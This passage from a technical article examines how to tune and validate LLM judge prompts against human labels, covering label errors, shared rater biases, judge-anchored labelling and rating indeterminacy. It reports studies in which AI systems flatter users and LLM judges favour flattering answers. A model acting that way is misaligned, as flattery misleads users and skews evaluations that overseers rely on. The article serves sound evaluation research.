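The closest experiment used question answering. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tuned prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic, using 30 training questions for each. In some runs, they replaced all the correct training answers with wrong or random ones and found no significant drop in test accuracy. Even after 100 rounds of tuning on wrong answers, the model didn't learn to give them.

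Melcer and colleagues think the optimizer mostly learned general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short, and rarely learned anything from a particular question. This is reassuring for optimizers that give only general advice, but a judge prompt often needs more specific guidance. Knowing the answer to one physics question helps little with the next, whereas a judge can learn how to grade all hinted exceptions from the label on one. A wrong label could be just as influential. The experiment could also have missed smaller effects. With 30 runs per setting, it had a 79% chance of detecting a large drop, but in the settings that used validation data, it had only five runs and a 12% chance.

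Wrong validation answers gave significantly worse results than correct ones in one of six comparisons, on arithmetic, but this could be chance given so many comparisons and so few runs. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) gives clearer evidence that errors in choosing among prompts can matter. It searched for the best of 20 prompts by having a language model repeatedly pick the better of two prompts' outputs. The search found the best prompt by the fourth round with an error-free judge, but with the language model as judge, it was still stuck at around sixth to eighth place on a task about geometric shapes. That judge kept making the same kind of mistake, though, whereas random errors would tend to cancel out over many comparisons.

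Melcer and colleagues also traced how a single wrong verdict became a rule. In their logic puzzles, the correct answer is occasionally "unknown". In one run, a critic model wrongly labeled a puzzle as having a definite solution. The optimizer generalized this error to all the puzzles, and the final prompt included an instruction never to accept "unknown" too early. The rule was based on a false claim, but it raised test accuracy because the model solving the puzzles was usually wrong when it answered "unknown".

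A mislabelled answer might similarly lead an optimizer to add "if in doubt, pass" to the prompt for the furniture shop's judge. If most doubtful answers are good, this rule would raise raw agreement and so score better in validation, even though the judge would miss more bad answers. The shop could catch the problem by also checking the miss rate.

Models can also struggle to infer rules when only a few examples are wrong. *Patterns Over Principles* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave models ten examples of a hidden rule and warned them that some might be wrong. On rules for changing lists of numbers, GPT-4o found the right rule in 39.9% of cases when all the examples were correct, 36.9% when one was wrong and 26.1% when three were. On a simple letter-shifting code, one wrong example raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.3% to 75.3% but cut DeepSeek-V3's from 50.0% to 24.3%. In one case,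 errors in the examples left overall accuracy unchanged but changed whether the model succeeded on 30% of the problems. These are older models, and current ones would probably do better.

### Keeping errors out of the prompt

The most direct remedy is to get better training labels. If three raters label each answer independently and the majority decides, an error rate of 10% falls to

$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3 = 2.8\%$$

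For a judge that is right 90% of the time, label errors would then cause about a fifth of the mismatches instead of half. Adjudication achieves the same with fewer labels. Two raters label every answer, and a third decides only when they differ, which happens on 18% of answers, so the average is 2.18 labels per answer instead of 3. The third rater shouldn't see the first two grades, because seeing them might let the more confident colleague's view prevail. A discussion, like the one the shop's agents have, carries the same risk but is better at revealing an unclear rule.

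It takes even less work to have someone regrade only the training mismatches before the optimizer uses them. If the optimizer learns only from mismatches, it can't derive new rules from the label errors that remain among the matches.

Written rationales, which Netflix's raters supplied for every failure, also help raters catch accidental labels. The agent who clicked FAIL by mistake would have nothing to write about the oak table and would probably notice the slip. But rationales take time, and a rater who has misread the answer will write a sensible reason for the wrong grade.

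A program can also require more evidence for each rule, as Ke and colleagues do with ANT-OR's two-error minimum, but this removes some real rules too. If a problem affects 1% of the shop's answers, 120 training answers have only about a one in three chance of containing it at least twice. For rare but serious problems, an agent should look at the proposed rule instead of letting the program drop it.

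Another way to test rules is to draft them from different samples. In Li and colleagues' method, a model writes one rule from all the examples and others from random subsets, some of which may contain no errors. The program keeps the rule that fits the most examples and then revises it. With 10% of the examples wrong, this method lost an average of 2.1 points of accuracy, compared with 3.6 to 8.5 for the alternatives. A judge optimizer could do the same by drafting criteria from several samples of labels and testing each draft on all the training labels.

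Shorter prompts leave less room for rules that explain a single label, but there is little direct evidence that a length limit helps. Only one of the eight sections in the prompt that Melcer and colleagues examined clearly affected accuracy, so a developer could have deleted most of the prompt with little effect on accuracy. But someone still has to check whether the rules are true, because that one section contained the false rule about "unknown", and deleting whatever doesn't improve the score would have left that rule in place.

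### Why relabelling only the mismatches inflates agreement

Regrading mismatches is a good way to clean training labels but a bad way to measure a judge. Suppose the judge and the labels are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, on 1,000 test answers:

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 810 | 90 |
| Judge wrong | 90 | 10 |

The measured agreement is 82%. An expert then regrades the 180 mismatches perfectly and corrects 90 labels. Agreement rises to 91%, although the prompt hasn't changed and the judge is right on only 90% of answers. The extra point comes from the 10 answers that the judge and the raters both got wrong, which the expert never saw because they weren't mismatches. If the judge and the raters tend to get the same answers wrong, agreement overstates accuracy by more. With 50 shared errors, agreement would start at 90% and rise to 95%,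 while the judge's true accuracy would still be 90%.

The corrected labels also favor the judge whose mismatches the expert checked. In the first example, a second judge with the same accuracy but independent errors would match 89.2% of the corrected labels, while the first judge would match 91%. A developer who corrects labels by checking the new prompt's mismatches, then compares the new prompt with the old one, could mistake this advantage for a real gain.

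Medical researchers know this problem as discrepant analysis. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* finds that it usually makes a laboratory test look better than it is. The size of the bias depends on how accurate the new, comparison and confirmatory tests are, and on how many specimens are abnormal. The number of abnormal specimens especially affects the bias in the measured share of them that the test catches. The US FDA tells manufacturers of medical tests not to use results altered in this way, and warns that two tests can agree and both be wrong.

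One design the FDA accepts is to recheck all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, and then adjust the estimate for the sampling. The furniture shop's judge matched 136 of 160 test labels. An expert could regrade the 24 mismatches and 40 random matches, mixed together, without seeing either the judge's grades or the old labels. Suppose the judge turns out to be right on 9 of the 24 mismatches and 38 of the 40 matches. Its estimated accuracy is

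$$\frac{9 + 136 \times \frac{38}{40}}{160} \approx 86\%$$

If the shop had corrected only the mismatches, it would have reported (136 + 9) / 160, or about 91%. The audit is small, so it adds 2 to 3 points of uncertainty to the estimate, but that is better than assuming every match is correct.

### More raters or more answers?

With a fixed budget, the shop can either have several agents label each answer or have one agent label each of a larger number of answers. To choose the better of two judges, it should usually label more answers. Dorner and Hardt prove this for large budgets and two-way labels, and a search over more than four billion combinations of settings found no exception for smaller budgets.

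The same two prompts, with true accuracies of 90% and 86%, can be compared using 300 labels with a 10% error rate. The better prompt wins about 95% of the time with one label on each of 300 answers, but about 86% of the time with three labels on each of 100 answers. The majority labels are more accurate, but the smaller sample contains far fewer answers on which the prompts differ. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also found that rankings of systems based on people's ratings were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings on half as many documents.

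Dorner and Hardt note that several labels per item can still be better if unlabelled items are expensive, if the exact accuracy matters more than the ranking, or if label errors favor the worse judge. Errors can favor the worse judge when its prompt has rules fitted to wrong labels and the developer scores it on those same labels. Scoring it on separate validation answers removes this advantage as long as the errors are random.

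*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, reached a more complicated answer. The researchers simulated comparisons of two models, using patterns of human disagreement from real datasets. The first model's answers followed the same distribution as people's, while the second model's included 30% random noise. The researchers looked for the smallest number of human labels that would reliably show a difference between the models.

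They measured the difference in several ways. Accuracy compares each model's most common label for an item with the raters' most common label. Total variation compares all the labels:

$$TV = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{m}\left|P_{model}(m \mid i) - P_{human}(m \mid i)\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of items, and $P(m \mid i)$ is the share of responses that give label $m$ to item $i$. If 70% of agents would pass an answer and the judge passes it in 90% of repeated runs, the difference for that answer is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

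| Dataset | Labels needed for accuracy | Raters per item | Labels needed for total variation | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive text | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 labels | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 labels | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

The best split between labeling more answers and getting more labels per answer depends on the measure. If most raters would pass an answer, one label usually shows the majority view, and the next label is more useful on a new answer. But a single label can't show whether 60% or 95% of raters would pass the answer. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for a wider audience, Korn and Welty (2026) warn that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few. Their warning applies mainly to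 measures of the whole range of opinion. For accuracy, one or two raters per item worked best on four of the five datasets.

The very high numbers of raters are hard to take literally. With 1,000 labels and 120 raters per item, only about eight comments get labeled, and with 250 labels and 240 raters, only one tweet does. This works in the simulation because the second model has the same amount of noise on every item. A real judge may fail only on hinted exceptions, and eight answers might not include any. The simulation also gives the model as many responses per item as there are raters, whereas most judges grade each answer once. Even within the study, confidence intervals for total variation at these budgets were narrowest with one to eight raters per item. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one kind of noise and didn't test their recommendations on newly collected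 labels.

The budgets may also be too low. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that significant results take more labels when it accounts for differences between individual raters, such as one being consistently stricter than another.

The furniture shop wants pass-or-fail grades that match the correct ones, so it should use its labels differently on each set. Having two agents label all 400 answers takes 800 labels. Instead, the shop could have two agents label only the 120 training answers and a third settle their differences, which would take about 260 labels if the agents differ on 18% of answers. That would leave 540 labels for validation and test answers. If the shop uses 100 of them to have a second agent label test answers, it gets a rough estimate of $e$ and still has 440 validation and test answers instead of 280.

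## What does a tuned judge learn from biases that raters share?

Extra raters reduce label errors only if the raters make different mistakes. A rater bias is a shared tendency to depart from what the label should measure. If all the furniture shop's agents put too much trust in long, confident answers, a third agent won't correct the other two. A judge tuned to their labels can pick up the same tendency, which will raise its test score.

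### Why a held-out test misses a shared bias

Suppose a customer asks whether the guarantee covers a sagging sofa cushion. The policy pages give two years for the frame but one for cushions. The chatbot says in three confident paragraphs that the two-year guarantee applies, and the agents pass the answer. When it gives another customer the correct period in one hesitant sentence, they fail that answer for not really addressing the question.

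Say that this habit produces the wrong label on 10% of answers, the same 10% whichever agent does the labelling, and that the agents make no other mistakes. Now compare two judge prompts. The careful one gives the correct grade 95% of the time, and the copying one gives the agents' grade 95% of the time. If their remaining errors have nothing to do with the agents' habit, the results are mirror images:

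| Prompt | Matches the agents' labels | Gives the correct grade |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 86% | 95% |
| Copying | 95% | 86% |

An optimizer would choose the prompt that copies the agents' shared biases, and that prompt would also score well on the test labels because they come from the same agents. Unlike random label errors, these errors can be predicted from an answer's length and tone, so a prompt could match every label, including the wrong ones.

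The usual safeguards don't help either. The score doesn't drop between validation and test, and the agents agree with each other perfectly. Going from 160 test labels to 16,000 would cut the standard error of the 95% from 1.7 points to 0.17, but the score would still measure agreement with the agents rather than correctness. A majority vote can make the labels worse. If each agent has an independent 80% chance of passing a confident wrong answer, a majority of three will pass it about 90% of the time. Rereading the mismatches won't reveal these answers, because the copying judge matches the agents on them.

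An incomplete guideline can have the same effect. In an October 2026 opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, Spurthi Tallam describes a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but omits the application deadline. Raters who check only the facts would all pass that answer.

### Confident wording and factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how tone affects raters. They told several models to answer either cautiously or assertively, without showing the raters these instructions. Crowdworkers then marked the outputs for factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares with a factual error were:

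| Instruction to the model | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive outputs were the most accurate according to the crowdworkers' labels but the least accurate according to the researchers'. The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but presumably many didn't when an answer sounded confident.

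The researchers' percentages seem to come from only 50 to 60 outputs per style, so their ranking of the styles is uncertain. They also acknowledge that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased. But the 22-point gap on assertive outputs is far too large to be due to chance. Tuning a judge to match the crowdworkers' labels would have rewarded it for treating confidence as a sign of accuracy.

Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with the overall quality scores that other crowdworkers gave. This figure is harder to interpret because better answers may sound more confident.

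### Length, formatting and flattery

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) looks for such tendencies in large sets of human preferences. It uses a program to find recurring differences between paired answers, describe them in words and estimate how each one affects an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant. On LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, headings, lists and bold text raised the chance of winning by 19 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, a set of crowdworkers' choices collected by Anthropic, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14 points. In Community Alignment, whose raters come from five countries, optimistic answers that left out criticism were 12 points more likely to win.

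These are correlations, and some of the preferences may be sensible. An answer that deflects a question is often less useful. A preference for length may also be sensible, since a longer answer may contain more of what the reader needs. Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive.

Citations are a clearer case. *Search Arena* (2025) found that people voted for answers with more citations, and that irrelevant citations helped almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). But *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found that people judging answers to scientific questions preferred fewer, more varied citations.

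The evidence on flattery is mixed too. In both experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of flattering, agreeable answers about 9% higher. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker effect in existing preference data. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The effect therefore depends heavily on who the raters are and what they are asked to do.

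Human labels can also make a judge less biased. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as flattery. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Tuning the judges to these people's labels should make them choose flattering answers less often. Whether tuning reduces or increases a bias depends on whether the raters or the untuned judge have more of it.

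### INSTAJUDGE: copying the raters' strictness on purpose

J.P. Morgan Chase's program INSTAJUDGE tries to give a judge the same "judgment bias" as the bank's raters, such as a habit of strict or lenient scoring. Jang and Silavong (2025), in *INSTAJUDGE*, describe how it chooses worked examples:

1. It draws ten sets of eight human-labelled examples. Each set has roughly the same mix of labels as the training data, with at least one example of every label.
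2. It runs the judge on each set and keeps the one on which the judge makes the most mistakes, since those examples should have the most to teach it.

If the furniture shop's agents had passed 90% of the training answers, the judge would see seven passes and one failure.

On four of the bank's own datasets, with GPT-4o as the judge, the chosen examples raised agreement with the raters by an average of 56% in relative terms. Adding rewritten instructions increased the gain to 64%, and rewritten instructions alone produced a gain of 27%.

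The reasoning behind the first step has a gap, because lenient agents and a good chatbot could both produce a 90% pass rate. The bank's labels don't settle which explanation is right. One person labelled each item, and a reviewer who could see the label and its justification then approved or rejected the label. The reviewers agreed 93% of the time, but seeing the labels and justifications may have swayed them.

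Jang and Silavong also tried the program on JudgeBench, where each pair contains one correct answer. Average accuracy across four subjects rose only from 46.5% to 50.9%, and in mathematics it fell from 40.0% to 33.3%. The training sets contained 6 to 30 pairs per subject, which may be why the gains were small. Still, the large gains at the bank show that the judge became more like the raters, which doesn't mean it became more accurate.

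Choosing prompt examples in the same proportions as the human labels may be risky when nearly everything passes. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, using mostly accepted answers as examples made the judge far too lenient. That judge was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and people had accepted only 57% and 64% of the answers in the two datasets, so the effect at a 90% pass rate is unknown. Before using a set with seven passing examples for each failing one, the shop should compare it with a balanced set on answers that somebody has checked against the policy pages.

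### SPLICE: a harsh judge or lenient raters?

An optimizer can make a judge prompt more lenient without being asked to. In *SPLICE*, Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026) present an optimizer from Amazon Web Services that divides a prompt into sections and can lock those that must not change. In one experiment, they used it to match judges to the human ratings in HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rated chatbot answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The optimizer maximized Spearman's rank correlation between the judge and the raters, averaged over the five criteria.

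Across six judge models, the hand-written prompt had an average correlation of 0.555, and the best search method reached 0.674. Both figures come from the 400 answers used to choose among prompts, so the second is somewhat too high. In the paper's sentiment classification experiment, the search gained 5.9 points on the validation items but only 0.1 on the test items. With 400 answers, luck probably explains only part of the judges' improvement, but the size of the real gain is unknown.

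The tuned prompt contains "default high" clauses. For example, the judge must give a 4 instead of a 3 unless it can name a specific claim that is clearly wrong and central to the answer. Acharya and colleagues explain these clauses as a guard against systematic under-scoring. That may be right, because a judge can easily mark an answer down for a trivial flaw. But the same clauses would help a judge match raters who overlook real errors outside the main point.

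The choice of measure complicates their explanation. Rank correlation doesn't measure strictness, so raising all the judge's scores equally would not improve the correlation. If the "default high" clauses did improve it, they must have changed the order of the answers. Alternatively, the clauses may have had no effect and been kept because they were added along with a useful change. The prompt contains other new rules about an overall score, which wasn't among the five criteria that the program measured.

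The average signed difference between the judge's scores and the raters' would be useful evidence. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* reports it for completeness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge scored completeness 0.12 lower than people did before tuning and 0.08 lower afterwards. These figures are consistent with averages over all 30 items, including the 20 that supplied the worked examples, so the improvement may come partly from giving the judge the answers. The signed difference also shows only that the judge is stricter than the raters, not which of them is right.

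To find that out, a developer needs answers of known quality. Suppose a developer takes 40 answers that an expert has verified as free of errors, and 40 more with a planted error that should limit the score to 3 under the guideline. The table shows how many might get a 4 or 5:

| | Raters | Judge without "default high" | Judge with "default high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 answers without errors | 37 | 24 | 36 |
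| 40 answers with a planted error | 27 | 6 | 26 |

In this invented case, the original judge was too harsh on good answers, and the clause fixed that. It also made the judge about as lenient as the raters on bad answers. If the bottom-right figure had stayed near 6, the clause would only have corrected the harshness. The rest of the prompt has to stay the same, or another new rule could have caused the change.

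### When raters see the judge's answer

A workflow can give raters a shared bias they didn't start with. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York, choosing from 20 themes related to health and vaccines. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

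| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least 3 of 5 people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all 5 people also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain text) |

GPT-4's labels didn't change, so its higher F1 score came entirely from the change in the human labels. The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show. The majority applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts without suggestions and 19 with them. People who saw suggestions felt more confident but didn't work faster.

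Some suggestions may have pointed out themes that people had missed, and without verified answers, the experiment could not distinguish this from deference. The task was also subjective, and the participants were crowdworkers, so Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would be harder to sway. Even so, a judge's agreement with people who have seen its answers is poor evidence that the judge is right.

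Suppose the shop's judge would match 85% of the agents' labels if they worked without seeing its grades. If the agents see the grades and give in half the time they would otherwise have disagreed, measured agreement becomes

$$0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.5 = 92.5\%$$

If the judge then gets worse and its independent agreement falls to 75%, the shop will measure 87.5%. The measured drop is only half the real one, and the score is still above the original 85%. Retuning on these labels would also be a mistake, because they now agree with many of the judge's errors.

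A model can also influence the labels less obviously, by settling disagreements between human raters. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Claude Opus 4.7 did this when the two raters disagreed, in 30 of 200 cases in one dataset and 28 of 200 in the other, and sided with the more lenient rater. This raised the acceptance rate that the judges had to exceed, which makes the study's finding about overly lenient judges more convincing. But a developer who tuned a judge to those labels would be tuning it partly to Claude's judgments.

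The shop should hide the judge's grades until an agent submits a label. If agents need the grades for their daily work, the shop can still measure agreement on a random sample that they label without seeing the grades.

### Checks for a learned bias

The most direct check is to change one feature of an answer without changing its quality. The shop could take 60 answers that misstate a policy and rewrite each to be longer and more confident, with the same claims. The judge should fail both versions. The shop should test both the untuned and tuned prompts. If the untuned judge passes 3 more of the rewrites than of the originals, and the tuned judge passes 19 more, tuning has probably made the judge more biased. To find out whether agents share the bias, the shop could show them the same pairs, with each agent seeing only one version from each pair.

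It is difficult to change only one feature of an answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a model add the feature to an answer and then rewrite the result without it, so that the model had rewritten both versions. This removes differences caused by rewriting, but somebody still has to check that the longer version contains no new facts. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) applies edits of this kind for 12 biases, including length, assertiveness and flattery, and finds that even strong judges are susceptible to several of them.

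Another check is to have different groups label the same answers independently. The shop could ask the people who maintain the policy pages to label 100 answers that the support agents have already graded. If most of the disagreements involve long, confident answers, somebody should check whether those answers are correct. Groups do differ in this way. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favored definitive answers by 8 points, while raters in another dataset, PRISM, disfavored definitive opinions by the same margin. But comparing groups can't reveal a bias that they all share.

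Answers with known errors can reveal a bias that raters share. The shop could mix 30 planted policy errors into the agents' normal work, half worded plainly and half worded confidently, and count how many of each the agents catch. The errors have to be realistic, because raters who pass an easy check can still miss subtle mistakes. Hosking and colleagues included some answers to the wrong question as an attention check, and crowdworkers rated them lower more than 97% of the time, but the same crowdworkers missed most factual errors in assertive answers.

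Somebody should read the tuned prompt for rules that reward tone, length or agreement without a good reason. Harmless-sounding words need checking too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose rubrics emphasized values such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, it wrongly agreed with users 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with rubrics that de-emphasized those values. The researchers had picked values likely to cause this, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Reading the prompt won't catch every problem, because worked examples can make a judge lenient even if no sentence tells it to be.

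If the shop finds a bias, it should correct the labels before it retunes the judge. It could require agents to copy the policy sentence that supports each claim before they pass an answer. Hosking and colleagues found that people who first checked a list of specific errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely.

### Bias or real preference?

Some of these tendencies reflect what people like. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site for comparing chatbots, attributes many effects of style and length to human judgment rather than to labelling mistakes. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) argues that if the goal is to match people, developers should correct a judge relative to human preferences, not to an absolute standard. On this view, developers should correct a judge if its scores don't reflect people's preference for clear, confident answers.

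That is a good argument when the label is supposed to measure what people like. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people each talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI system, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. The participants' choices are valid labels for a judge that predicts which system people will want to keep talking to, but they would be poor labels for a judge that rates advice.

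A practical way to decide is to write the tendency down as a rule and ask whether the person responsible for the guideline would approve it. The furniture shop's manager might well accept "prefer numbered steps for furniture assembly", but not "pass a wrong guarantee period if the answer sounds sure". For less obvious cases, the shop can show agents the relevant policy page and see whether they stand by their labels. It can also check whether customers who received the preferred kind of answer asked for fewer refunds or wrote in again less often. Asking customers what they want may not be enough, since *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out that people's stated wishes may differ from what they prefer in use.

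If tone turns out to matter to customers, the shop can give it its own criterion. The judge would then grade tone separately from accuracy, and a confident style couldn't make up for an invented policy.

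## Should a judge match the majority of raters, or something else?

If the furniture shop grades tone separately, the obvious standard is what its customers think of the tone. A vote among support agents is a less obvious standard for whether the chatbot stated the guarantee correctly. Tuning to human labels usually takes the majority label as the right answer for both criteria.

### The case for agreement

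For some criteria, the raters' opinion determines the correct grade. If "friendly" means that customers find an answer friendly, and 80 out of 100 customers do, then the answer is friendly. A judge that grades it as cold is wrong, however good its rationale sounds.

Requiring a judge to agree with people also helps outsiders hold its developer to account. Otherwise, the developer could dismiss every mismatch by claiming that the judge is more accurate than the raters.

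Agreement among AI judges can't replace this check. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), five AI judges and six Rwandan clinicians scored answers to questions from community health workers. The average weighted kappa was 0.53 between two AI judges, 0.32 between two clinicians, and 0.22 between an AI judge and a clinician. The AI judges would have looked reliable if they had been compared only with each other. Nearly all of them also gave every answer a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, while the clinicians saw problems in some answers.

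The argument about accountability is a strong reason to compare a judge with people, but a weaker reason to maximize agreement. A developer who investigates the mismatches can conclude that some of the labels are wrong, whereas an optimizer that maximizes agreement counts every mismatch as the judge's mistake.

### When several grades are reasonable

A majority label doesn't show whether the minority made a mistake or chose another reasonable grade. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study criteria with more than one valid reading, so that a careful rater could defend more than one grade. Most labelling forms still make the rater pick one, which the paper calls forced choice. The alternative is to ask for a response set, meaning every grade the rater considers reasonable.

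Suppose the furniture shop promises refunds within 14 days on its policy pages, and the chatbot writes that "most customers get their money within a week". Ten agents grade the answer. Two think only PASS is reasonable because the remark is just an observation. Three think only FAIL is reasonable because customers will take it as a promise. The other five could defend either grade, but they have to choose one, and four of them pick PASS. The shop records six passes and four fails, so the majority label is PASS, although eight of the ten agents consider FAIL reasonable.

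Guerdan and colleagues write this process as a formula:

$$O_i = F_i\,E_i\,\theta_i^*$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the share of raters who would give each response set to item $i$ if they graded carefully. The matrix $E_i$ contains the probabilities that a rater slips and reports a different set. $F_i$ contains the probabilities of picking each single grade from a given set, and $O_i$ is the resulting split of single grades. If the agents make no slips, $E_i$ changes nothing, and the refund answer gives

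$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0 & 0.8\\ 0 & 1 & 0.2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\ 0.3\\ 0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\ 0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

The columns stand for agents who accept only PASS, only FAIL, and both.

A second group of agents, 60% of whom accept only PASS and 40% only FAIL, would produce the same 60-to-40 split, but only 40% of them consider FAIL reasonable, compared with 80% in the first group. Hiring a hundred more agents wouldn't reveal the difference if each still had to pick one grade. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without slips, single grades reveal the response sets only if the form has a separate option for each possible set. For a pass-or-fail criterion, that means adding a third option, "either".

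A developer can then summarize the same ten opinions in four ways:

| Summary | Result for the refund answer |
|---|---|
| Most common single grade | PASS |
| Split of single grades | 60% PASS, 40% FAIL |
| Share of raters who consider each grade reasonable | PASS 70%, FAIL 80% |
| Every grade that at least half of the raters consider reasonable | PASS and FAIL |

### How two judges can change places

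The choice of summary can change which judge looks better. Suppose the shop decides to hold back any answer that at least half of its agents could reasonably label FAIL. Of 100 answers, 70 are clearly good, 10 are clearly bad, and 20 resemble the refund answer. The majority label for those 20 is PASS, but the shop should hold them back under the new rule.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly good answers passed (of 70) | 68 | 66 |
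| Borderline answers passed (of 20) | 18 | 5 |
| Clearly bad answers failed (of 10) | 9 | 9 |
| Matches with the majority label | 95 | 80 |
| Matches with the shop's decision to send or hold back | 79 | 90 |
| Answers failed (the shop would hold back 30) | 13 | 28 |

Tuning to majority labels would select judge A, which lets through 18 of the 20 answers the shop wants to stop. It would also give the manager a badly wrong estimate of how many answers have a problem.

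Judge B may even interpret the borderline answers as the agents do but pick the opposite label when in doubt. The shop can check this by asking both judges for response sets. Suppose that over many runs on the refund answer, judge A includes PASS every time and FAIL in 10% of runs, while judge B includes PASS in 80% and FAIL in 90%. The agents' shares were 70% for PASS and 80% for FAIL. The mean squared error is then (0.3² + 0.7²) / 2 = 0.29 for judge A and (0.1² + 0.1²) / 2 = 0.01 for judge B.

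### How often this happens

Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models on 11 real rating tasks. Judges chosen by their agreement with single grades performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by response sets, though the typical loss is smaller. In one example on Guerdan's page for the accompanying software, OpenAI's o3-mini is the best judge but ranks fourth by forced choice.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), used simulations to test when the problem is serious. Majority agreement became unreliable when people and judges leaned in opposite directions on doubtful items, as the agents and judge B do. Random errors in the human labels had less effect on the choice of judge, even when raters reported the wrong response set 30% of the time, because such errors affect all the judges being compared.

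Collecting three ratings per item instead of one helped more than any other change the researchers tested. This doesn't conflict with the earlier advice to label more answers once each, because collecting three ratings per item also triples the number of labels. One rating per item was as good as three when the form had an option for every response set, and adding those options is an easy improvement for a pass-or-fail criterion.

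The earlier version also includes a study of toxicity that shows how much can depend on the doubtful cases. It used Civil Comments, a collection of online comments whose raters had each picked one grade. The data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one category, so the researchers had to assume how many of the raters in it would also have accepted "toxic". They called this share $\beta$ and tried five values. For each one, they counted a comment as toxic if at least half of the raters would accept that label, and measured how often a judge made the same decision:

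| $\beta$ | Judge that best matched the majority labels | Judge with the lowest response-set error | Best of the five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.06 (Mistral Small) | 0.61 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| 0.1 | 0.66 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.26 (Mistral Small) | 0.66 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| 0.2 | 0.68 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.52 (Mistral Small) | 0.68 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| 0.3 | 0.55 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.79 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 0.84 (Mistral Small) |
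| 0.4 | 0.42 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.96 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 1.00 (Mistral Small) |

Majority labels selected the best judge when $\beta$ was 0.2 or less and a poor one when $\beta$ was higher. The response-set error did the reverse, so it wasn't generally safer in this study.

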